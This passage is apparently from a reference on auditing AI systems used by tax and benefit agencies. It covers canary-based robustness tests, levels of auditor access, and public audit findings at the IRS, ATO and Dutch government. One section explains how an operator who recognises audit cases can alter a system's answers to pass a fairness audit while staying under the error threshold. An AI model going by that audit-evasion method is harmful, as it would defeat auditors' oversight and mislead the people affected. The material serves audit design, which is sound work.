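Zhou and colleagues simulated an AI system that answered 448 science questions and was weak in chemistry. Auditors who sampled evenly from the known subject groups often passed the faulty system. An adaptive auditor, which retrained a small neural network after each answer to predict where the next errors would be, found the weakness much more often. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases.

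The second experiment used a language model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as their housing situation, from 81 clinical notes. The model's agreement with human readers was 88 percent overall but ranged from 58 to 100 percent across 28 categories, 11 of which were below the threshold of 83 percent. The adaptive auditor started without information about which categories were weak. It learned to predict errors from the scores of the cases it had already sampled, and gradually concentrated its sampling on the weak categories.

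If the minimum group size ε is too large, a small group can suffer badly without counting as a failure mode. In an agency with 40,000 claims, an ε of 5 percent means groups of at least 2,000. If the system gets the same 150 households wrong every time and everyone else right, its accuracy is at least 92.5 percent in any such group, so it has no failure mode at a threshold of 90 percent. The auditor should therefore base ε on how many people the agency could tolerate harming repeatedly.

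### Planting canaries in the training data

Average robustness can also hide severe failures. Imagine two fraud models that each let 42 of 300 flagged frauds escape. A claimant can escape the first only by changing her rent, hours and moving-in date almost as far as the threat model allows. With the second, 40 of the 42 claimants can escape by changing just the rent by 1 percent. Both models have an escape rate of 14 percent, but the second is much easier to beat, and an innocent rounding error could change its answer.

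Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for such weak spots with *canaries*, training examples that the auditor deliberately mislabels. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reference model and use it to find examples that a small change could push into another class.
2. Give these examples the most plausible wrong label, and train the defended model on data that include them.
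3. Keep the canaries whose wrong label the model has learned.
4. Search for the smallest change to each canary that makes the model return to the true label.

Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced 1 percent of the training examples with canaries. With a standard form of adversarial training, ordinary attacks succeeded on 36.8 percent of the images that the model had classified correctly. The search restored the true label for 91.1 percent of the learned canaries, and for 61 percent it needed at most half of the permitted change. With two other defenses, ordinary attacks succeeded at similar rates, 35.5 and 38.7 percent, but the search restored the true label for 88.6 and 64.3 percent of the learned canaries.

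Jung and Szyller also tested defenses with a proof that no change within a certain radius can alter the answer. For one of them, the average radius was 0.449 for ordinary images but only 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded inside a proven radius, but the proofs gave the canaries, which are the weakest cases, very little protection.

The contrast between 37 and 91 percent exaggerates the danger to ordinary cases. The auditor picks canaries that are easy to push across a decision boundary. Their false labels also conflict with what the model learns from similar images, so undoing a false label may well be easier than causing a new error. Jung and Szyller say that the audit's results do not describe an average sample, so the method is better for comparing defenses than for estimating how often attacks succeed.

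Testing with canaries also requires access to the training data and at least one extra training run. For a tax model, the auditor would have to use a separate copy and make sure it never went into service. The experiments covered only images, so the value of canaries for tax or benefit records is unknown. A simpler step is to report the cost of the cheapest successful lie for each case, along with the overall escape rate.

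### What each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude

The auditor's access limits which conclusions the evidence can support.

| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How the system answered the tested cases; that a particular weakness exists | Why it failed; whether worse failures exist elsewhere |
| White-box | How well it withstands attacks that use its parameters; what holds for a whole range of inputs, if a proof succeeds | Whether the data feeds, settings and staff around it work as claimed |
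| Documentary | What the builders tested, on which version, and what they left out | How the system behaves in cases the records do not cover |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies access by what investigators can obtain, whatever their official role, and gives less weight to conclusions from black-box access. An official auditor who can only submit queries is therefore in a weaker position than a junior engineer who has the model file. Organizations that use an outside supplier's model typically have what the paper calls grey-box access. A benefits agency with such a model cannot give its auditor more access than the supplier has agreed to provide, so it should negotiate audit access before it signs the contract.

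More internal detail does not necessarily make an audit better. A full list of model weights, for example, would not help an auditor find out why half of the payroll file never arrived. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests whether reports written with the help of a language model use evidence that fits their claims. It explicitly does not conclude that white-box access generally improves audits. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that no single party can see everything. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often notice behavior that controlled tests miss.

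*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of companies that build the most advanced AI. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on black-box tests and largely trust what the company tells them. They can find obvious gaps but may miss differences between the company's documents and its actual practice. At the second level, they spend months repeating some of the company's own tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a determined effort to hide something.

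The two highest levels aim to detect deliberate deception through continuous monitoring. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged these levels not yet feasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. Most public-sector systems are far smaller than the companies they had in mind, but a public auditor can cheaply copy one practice from the second level by rerunning a sample of the supplier's tests and comparing the results.

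### Answers that differ from those in everyday use

The answers an auditor receives may differ from those the system gives in everyday use. This can happen innocently, for example if the test copy runs an older version or has different settings. But an operator who recognizes the auditor's cases could also deliberately treat them more favorably.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in fairness audits, which compare the share of favorable decisions that two groups receive. The auditor collects cases whose right answers are known from an independent source. If the system gets too many of these cases wrong, that suggests someone has altered its answers.

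In an invented example, an auditor has 1,000 claims whose facts careful investigators have established. Good models make about 100 errors on such claims, so the auditor treats more than 120 as suspicious. A supplier whose system flags one group too often changes 50 of its flags to clearances for the audit. If 40 of those flags were right and 10 were wrong, errors rise from 100 to 130 and the auditor notices. If 30 were right and 20 were wrong, errors rise only to 110, which is too few to make the auditor suspicious.

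The auditor must keep these cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an operator who knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that seem both fair and honest, as long as such answers exist. A public data set therefore gives no protection against this manipulation. Private cases do not always help either, because if the right answers would themselves pass the fairness test, the operator's changes can bring its answers closer to them, making them look like those of a better model.

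Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested audits of 100 to 5,000 cases, using US census records and photographs of celebrities. Operators could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the task was to judge whether a person was smiling, larger audits reduced the difference an operator could hide to zero. In the other three setups, operators could still hide some of the difference. Honest models make few errors on an easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. Fraud is hard to predict, so a dishonest supplier can hide more.

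An auditor should therefore also check the system's answers during the audit against its real decisions. For example, the auditor can resubmit 500 claims that the agency decided before it knew about the audit and compare the new scores with the saved ones. The agency should be able to explain any difference between scores from the same version of the system. This check needs trustworthy logs, and it works best if the supplier cannot tell the resubmitted claims from new ones.

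### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

Owotogbe and colleagues' list of 44 requirements is the fullest account so far of what a robustness audit should include. The researchers screened 2,890 records and selected 74 publications. In October 2026 they reported a survey of 128 practitioners, in which 81.2 percent of 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. Nobody has rated the requirement on outside suppliers' components, because it came from comments in that survey.

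Agreement ranged from 72 percent, for involving people according to their exposure to failures, to 88 percent, for using audit tools that work with the existing system. These figures are weak evidence that the list would improve an audit. Of the 1,720 people invited, 143 responded. Four-fifths of the respondents had three years' experience or less of assessing or auditing robustness, and more than half were under 25. Agreeing that an auditor should check data quality is also much easier than deciding how many errors are too many.

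Nobody has yet used the list in a real audit or tested whether two auditors using it would reach the same conclusion about the same system. For now, it is mainly useful as a checklist for finding gaps. One requirement that often applies is that auditors state what they could not inspect and how this limits their conclusion.

### Three forms of opinion

An opinion should answer the claim that the operator made, including its stated conditions and threat model. Three forms cover most cases.

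| Opinion | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence meets every criterion under all the stated conditions | The junction's AI causes no more delay than the fixed plan with up to 20 percent of detectors missing |
| Supported within limits | The evidence meets the criteria under some of the conditions | The grid forecast meets its limit when every region is equally likely to lose its readings |
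| Not supported | The system fails a criterion, or the evidence is too weak | 14 percent of flagged frauds escape version 4.2 of the benefit model; the limit is 10 percent |

A "not supported" opinion should state whether the system failed or lacks usable test records, because a failed system needs repairs and an untested one needs tests. The auditor should not let a good result on one criterion offset a bad result on another. When the benefits agency lowered its cut-off, the system missed fewer frauds but flagged too many honest claimants, so the claim as a whole was still not supported.

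Limits can also make an opinion misleading. If a forecast passes only in mild weather but the operator needs it mainly on winter evenings, "supported within limits" sounds much better than the evidence justifies. It would be better to conclude that the claim is not supported for the intended use and report the mild-weather result separately.

The full report should identify the version tested, the data and the test conditions, so that another auditor can repeat the work. Owotogbe and colleagues also want it to list unresolved problems and follow-up actions. If a conclusion depends on a claim by the operator that the auditor did not verify, the auditor should disclose this next to the conclusion.

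### When to reopen an opinion

Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings carry explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For the systems in this reference, the following events should normally reopen an opinion:

- a new model version, retraining, or a change to the cut-off, input software or a supplier's component
- a new tax law, benefit rule, power line or road layout that changes the cases the system meets
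- a serious failure, or a sharp rise in successful appeals
- a newly reported method of attack
- the loss of a safeguard that the opinion relied on, such as a second source of weather data.

Repeating the whole audit after every small change would be wasteful, and one practitioner in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues warned against it. Instead, the auditor can list the events that affect each claim and the tests to repeat when they occur. A new cut-off may require only a recount of saved scores, while retraining requires a new search for false inputs that cost little to supply. A full audit is impractical each time the IRS reruns its model for individual returns, but the IRS could run a fixed set of test returns and call the auditor if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

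An opinion also needs an expiry date, because some changes happen too slowly to trigger a review. Taxpayers may gradually learn which entries attract attention, or control-room staff may get out of practice at working without the AI. A year is a reasonable starting point for a benefit-fraud model, since it covers one full cycle of renewals.

### How much to publish

The public needs enough detail to judge the opinion, but some details would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest a summary or redacted report for the public and a full report for the organization's leaders and, in some cases, regulators. An agency might be tempted to keep every embarrassing result out of the public version, so the auditor should decide what to remove after hearing the agency's reasons.

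For the benefit-fraud model, the public report can state the claim, the criteria, the number of cases, the 14 percent escape rate and the opinion. It can also say that claimants escaped by changing their own answers, but it should leave out the exact combinations of answers that worked and the weight of each answer. For the grid forecast, it can give the overall result of 0.8 percent and say that one region fails its limit, but it should not name the region until the operator has installed a second data link.

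The auditor should publish full details of errors that nobody can exploit. Once an agency has stopped using a swapped formula or an averaging rule, the details don't help an attacker, but they help the people affected recognize their own cases and appeal. The auditor should also set a date for releasing details that were too dangerous to publish at first. If the agency has not fixed the weakness by then, the auditor can postpone the release once and state publicly that the repair is late.

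## What government auditors have checked and found

Public auditors have examined AI at the American and Australian tax offices and across the Dutch government. They have mostly asked which AI systems agencies run, who is responsible for each, and whether staff kept records of their tests. They have much less often run a system themselves to check whether its answers are right.

### Two guides for public auditors

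A *supreme audit institution* is a country's independent public auditor, such as the GAO in the United States. In November 2020, the institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint white paper on auditing machine learning. Germany's institution, the Bundesrechnungshof, calls it the first internationally agreed guide of its kind in its *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The institutions drew on pilot audits, research and their experience with ordinary software projects. The guide includes a catalogue of audit questions and a tool that turns them into a questionnaire for a particular audit.

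The guidance on robustness mainly concerns sound testing. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary by Beckstrom, a data scientist at Norway's audit office, warns that a model tested on the data used to build it will look too good and do worse on new cases. An auditor with enough technical knowledge can check whether the agency's results are reproducible and train other models for comparison. Beckstrom also lists data security among the risks and notes that auditors may need to examine the surrounding IT systems. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from Britain's National Audit Office, adds that developers often optimize one numerical measure and neglect other requirements, such as fairness and legal compliance. Neither summary mentions simulated attacks.

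Two months after the white paper, the Netherlands Court of Audit published its own framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The framework covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning, so an agency can't avoid it by arguing that its software is not AI. It has requirements for governance, privacy, the model and its data, and *IT general controls*, which are the ordinary safeguards around any computer system, such as rules on who may log in or change the software. It deals with security mainly through these controls.

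Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, describe how the Court forms an opinion:

1. Auditors rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using interviews and documents that the agency submits.
2. They rate the remaining risk. It is high if the controls are ineffective, but they may lower the rating because of the context or another safeguard.
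3. They decide whether the algorithm complies with the framework.
4. If it does not, they decide whether to record a shortcoming against the minister.

Suppose a benefits agency has no list of the people who can change its fraud model's cut-off. Auditors would rate the control ineffective and the risk high, but they might lower the risk to medium if a second person has to approve every change. They can complete all four steps without trying to change the cut-off themselves.

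Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, has since combined the two guides in its *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*. One question in it is whether the agency's risk analysis covered the application, the surrounding IT, the preparation of the data and the processes involved. Auditors could find, for example, that an agency had studied its fraud model carefully but never considered the payroll data fed into it.

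### Whether agencies know what they run

Auditors can't test a system that the agency has left off its list. GAO's audit of the IRS, from April 2024 to March 2026, concentrated on the agency's AI inventory. GAO checked the inventory for blank fields and inconsistent dates, interviewed officials and looked for missing tools. It found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked a status or a stage of development.

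Some of the missing tools came from contractors. The IRS's criminal investigators used several AI tools to gather online information for their cases. The officials responsible knew about the agency's AI rules but did not realize the rules applied to contracted tools. The IRS also omitted the AI that the company ID.me uses to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials did not know the service used AI.

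There may be more such tools. About 80 percent of the IRS's AI uses involve some contracting, and by May 2025 procurement staff had not reviewed existing contracts for AI. Searching those contracts for the term "AI" would help, but contracts often describe the result the IRS wants without naming the technology.

GAO and the IRS disagreed about what counts as one use of AI. The IRS had built a model to help select returns for research examinations, and two other business units now use it to select returns with a high risk of noncompliance. The IRS put all three uses in one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS would assess the risks in each setting. GAO has the better argument on robustness, because the units deal with different taxpayers and a model that works well for one group may make many more errors on another.

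In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit carried out a broader but less detailed review, asking 70 government organizations about their AI. The organizations reported 433 systems, of which 167 were experimental and 141 had ended. The public register of algorithms listed only 5 percent of the 433. For more than half of the systems, the organizations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks.

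For 35 percent of the systems in use, they also did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set goals in advance. Without a goal to measure against, even a careful test could not show whether a system had passed.

All these figures come from the organizations themselves, which classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". The Court warned that the organizations have an incentive to choose a low category, because high-risk systems will have to meet extra requirements under the EU's AI Act.

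### Records of testing and monitoring

The most direct evidence about testing at the IRS comes from a TIGTA audit, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which Targeted News Service dates to September 24, 2026. TIGTA interviewed program managers and data scientists and examined the records of five high-impact AI uses. Bracken reports that one of the five had documents describing its testing procedures, while the other four had no testing documents.

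IRS managers told TIGTA that their staff had checked whether the data were suitable, but that documenting and standardizing the checks had not been a priority. They may be right, so the four systems were not necessarily untested. But without records, nobody can repeat the checks or find out which version of the model they covered.

Five cases are also too few to show precisely how common the problem is, though they do show that it exists. If TIGTA had picked them at random from a large number of uses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share with testing documents would run from under 1 percent to about 72 percent.

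The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendations and said it had already introduced standard procedures for assessing data. It also promised that by November 2026 it would complete the impact assessments that memorandum M-25-21 requires for its deployed high-impact uses. By early December it did not appear to have published the outcome. Even if the IRS met the deadline, the systems were already in use, so the assessments came too late to keep a faulty system from affecting taxpayers.

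TIGTA's *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024) called for faster progress. But according to GAO, the IRS suspended its central reviews of AI in March 2025, after federal guidance changed, and left oversight to the business units that used the systems. It brought back expert reviews of high-impact uses in February 2026.

In 2025 Australia's national audit office (ANAO) rated the Australian Taxation Office's (ATO) arrangements for adopting AI "partly effective". The ATO had 43 AI models of its own in production in May 2024, and it had not completed the required data ethics assessments for 74 percent of them, or about 32. In ANAO's view, the ATO had given too little attention to ethical and legal questions, which made it harder to show that its models were fair, reliable and safe.

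The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the 14 models that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had deployed since July 2023. The ATO had tested and validated them in different ways, and ANAO found no evidence that the ATO monitored their performance afterward. ANAO also examined models that deal with work-related expenses, a common tax deduction. The ATO had assessed two possible biases in these models, but ANAO found little evidence that it had considered whether the data were fit for purpose.

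The lack of monitoring is probably the more serious problem for taxpayers, because a model could get worse after a change in the law without anyone at the ATO noticing. TIGTA had criticized the IRS on the same point in 2025. The ATO accepted all seven of ANAO's recommendations and planned to introduce agency-wide monitoring by December 2026.

### Who can change the system

The Netherlands Court of Audit first applied its framework on a larger scale in 2022, when it examined nine algorithms from nine organizations. It chose systems in current use that had a large effect on people or a high risk of misuse, and it included both simple and complex ones. The results appear in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three of the nine met all the basic requirements:

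- a system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive
- a program that matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations
- a program that checks whether benefit payments are in order.

The other six fell short. Six of the nine organizations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This weakness seems common to all the failures, since the three organizations that passed presumably did know. One of the six was the tax administration's benefits department, which had wrongly accused parents in the childcare benefits scandal. Its housing-benefit algorithm pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the others to an official. Someone with unauthorized access could corrupt the data behind either kind of decision. The Court reported this as a risk and did not say anyone had done it.

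Outsourcing caused further problems. Two organizations had outside parties develop and manage their algorithms without agreeing on who was responsible for what. One of them, the national identity office, could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. An outside auditor will also struggle to check an algorithm's answers if the office that uses it can't.

A system can meet the basic requirements and still be vulnerable to deception. Suppose a driver puts a copy of someone else's license plate on his car and speeds past a camera. The program that matches fines to registrations may work correctly and still send the fine to the wrong person. Auditors will find this weakness only if their threat model includes copied plates.

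The Netherlands Court of Audit also found that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank, which pays pensions and some benefits, stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. In its press release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service to its findings particularly worrying.

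American auditors have found similar weaknesses outside the tax system. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general concluded that the department had put introducing AI ahead of security controls, according to MeriTalk. The department's critical AI systems did not fully meet cybersecurity and governance requirements.

### What each audit examined

The table compares the five main audits with the Dutch inspectorate's investigation of OXREC, the probation service's risk score. A dash means the auditors' published descriptions of their work do not mention the item.

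| Audit | Inventory | Documents | Data quality | Recalculation of results | Simulated attack | Consequences for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact IRS uses (2026) | Partly | Yes | Records of the agency's checks | – | – | – |
| IRS inventory (2026) | Yes | Yes | Inventory entries only | – | – | – |
| Australian tax models (2025) | Partly | Yes | Records of the agency's checks | – | – | Whether ethics assessments existed |
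| Nine Dutch algorithms (2022) | – | Yes | Documents and interviews | – | – | Risks such as bias, but not actual harm |
| 433 Dutch systems (2024) | Yes | – | – | – | – | Whether agencies had weighed risks |
| OXREC (2026) | – | Yes | Definitions of inputs | Yes | – | – |

None of these auditors appears to have run a simulated attack. TIGTA relied on interviews and records for the five high-impact uses. GAO tested data to find gaps in the inventory, not weaknesses in the models. The Dutch auditors judged the nine algorithms from documents and interviews, and their survey of 433 systems used the organizations' own answers. The Australian auditor-general wrote that her office was still developing the ability to do more technical audits. An audit office could have run attack tests and kept them confidential, as GAO kept some of its findings on IRS security, but nothing in the published accounts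 suggests this.

Two investigations came closer to the tests described in earlier sections. The Dutch inspectors recalculated OXREC's results, and TIGTA's staff tried an IRS chatbot. These tests showed how the systems behave in normal use, but did not include attempts to deceive them.

These audits also reveal little about AI in electricity or traffic control. Two of the nine Dutch algorithms concern drivers, but neither controls traffic signals. In the 2024 survey, the infrastructure ministry reported 84 AI systems, as many as the justice and asylum ministries, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). That total does not show how many, if any, control traffic. Public auditors may also have no mandate to audit private grid companies, in which case the energy regulator would have to audit them or require an audit.

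### Why auditors rely on documents

What auditors check depends partly on what they are asked. Members of Congress asked GAO how the IRS uses AI, how good its inventory is and how it manages its investments. GAO could answer these questions without attacking a model. ANAO set out to assess whether the ATO had effective arrangements for adopting AI, and the auditor-general described audits of governance as a first step.

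Skills are another constraint. The British audit office says that auditors need to understand common programming languages, use suitable software and know the basics of cloud services. Its Australian counterpart expects to invest in knowledge, methods and skills before it can test AI tools more deeply. Beckstrom, however, argues that many useful questions need no special expertise. For example, an auditor can ask what the agency wanted to achieve, or who will maintain the model after the consultants leave.

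Agencies are also short of staff, which limits what they can show an auditor. GAO reports that the IRS's AI governance team lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contract support in 2025. The team stopped checking the quality of inventory entries because the checks required long meetings with the people responsible for each AI use. A separate team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and paused or suspended its support for 10 of 11 AI projects.

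The IRS has not closed the gap by hiring. It was under a hiring freeze and had not identified which AI skills it lacked. Its total headcount is now in line with historical levels, but TIGTA found that the cuts "occurred rapidly and resulted in the departure of many experienced employees" (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*). Officials also told GAO that fewer examiners will produce fewer examination results, which may leave too little data to retrain the models. Auditors also need those results to check the models.

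Suppliers can also limit an auditor's access, and the agency may not be able to provide the missing information itself. The British office notes that public bodies without in-house expertise may take on a model without understanding how to maintain it.

Reading documents is useful even when an auditor has the skills and access to do more. A document review can cover dozens of systems in the time a few technical tests would take, and it reveals problems that no attack test would find, such as a contract that makes nobody responsible for errors. The Dutch auditors also found that agencies with weak governance tended to have other weaknesses. For example, an agency that did not monitor an algorithm's performance often had no evidence that it had reduced the model's risks either. Poor records can therefore help an auditor decide where to look more closely.

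### What hands-on tests add

Good records are much weaker evidence that a system works. Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example has complete files on version 4.2 of its fraud model, including a named owner, an up-to-date access list and a report showing 95 percent accuracy. The agency could pass a document review even though 14 percent of the frauds the model flags can escape detection through small false answers. The auditors would learn this only if they or the agency searched for such answers.

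Hands-on tests can also settle questions that documents leave open. IRS managers said their staff had checked the data, but TIGTA could not confirm this from the files for four of the five uses. Auditors could take 200 past returns, compare the model's inputs with the original entries and count the differences. This would show whether the data are sound now, but not whether the earlier checks took place, which matters less to taxpayers.

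*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) makes a similar case for deeper access, arguing that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone. It also calls on auditors to disclose what access they had. The Dutch description of the four steps is a good example of such disclosure, since it makes clear that the opinions depend on documents and interviews.

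Existing guidance still tends to treat attacks as a secondary concern. The *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, deals mainly with bias and marks its section on adversarial audits as optional. Skipping that section may be reasonable for a program that transcribes meetings, but it is harder to justify for a fraud model, because some of the people the model scores have a strong reason to deceive it.

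Technical testing takes a lot of staff time, but an audit office does not have to test every system. Suppose an office has 600 working days a year to audit 30 AI systems, a document review takes 10 days, and a technical test takes 60. If it only ran technical tests, it would cover 10 systems. If it reviewed the documents for all 30, it would have 300 days left, enough for five technical tests.

It could choose four of the five by the Dutch criteria of impact and risk, and pick the fifth at random from the systems that agencies classify as low-risk. Random selection would give agencies a reason to classify their systems honestly, and it might uncover a serious fault that didn't appear in the paperwork. For a first test, recalculating results is often better than simulating an attack. It needs fewer specialist skills, and in the OXREC case it showed how much the errors mattered.
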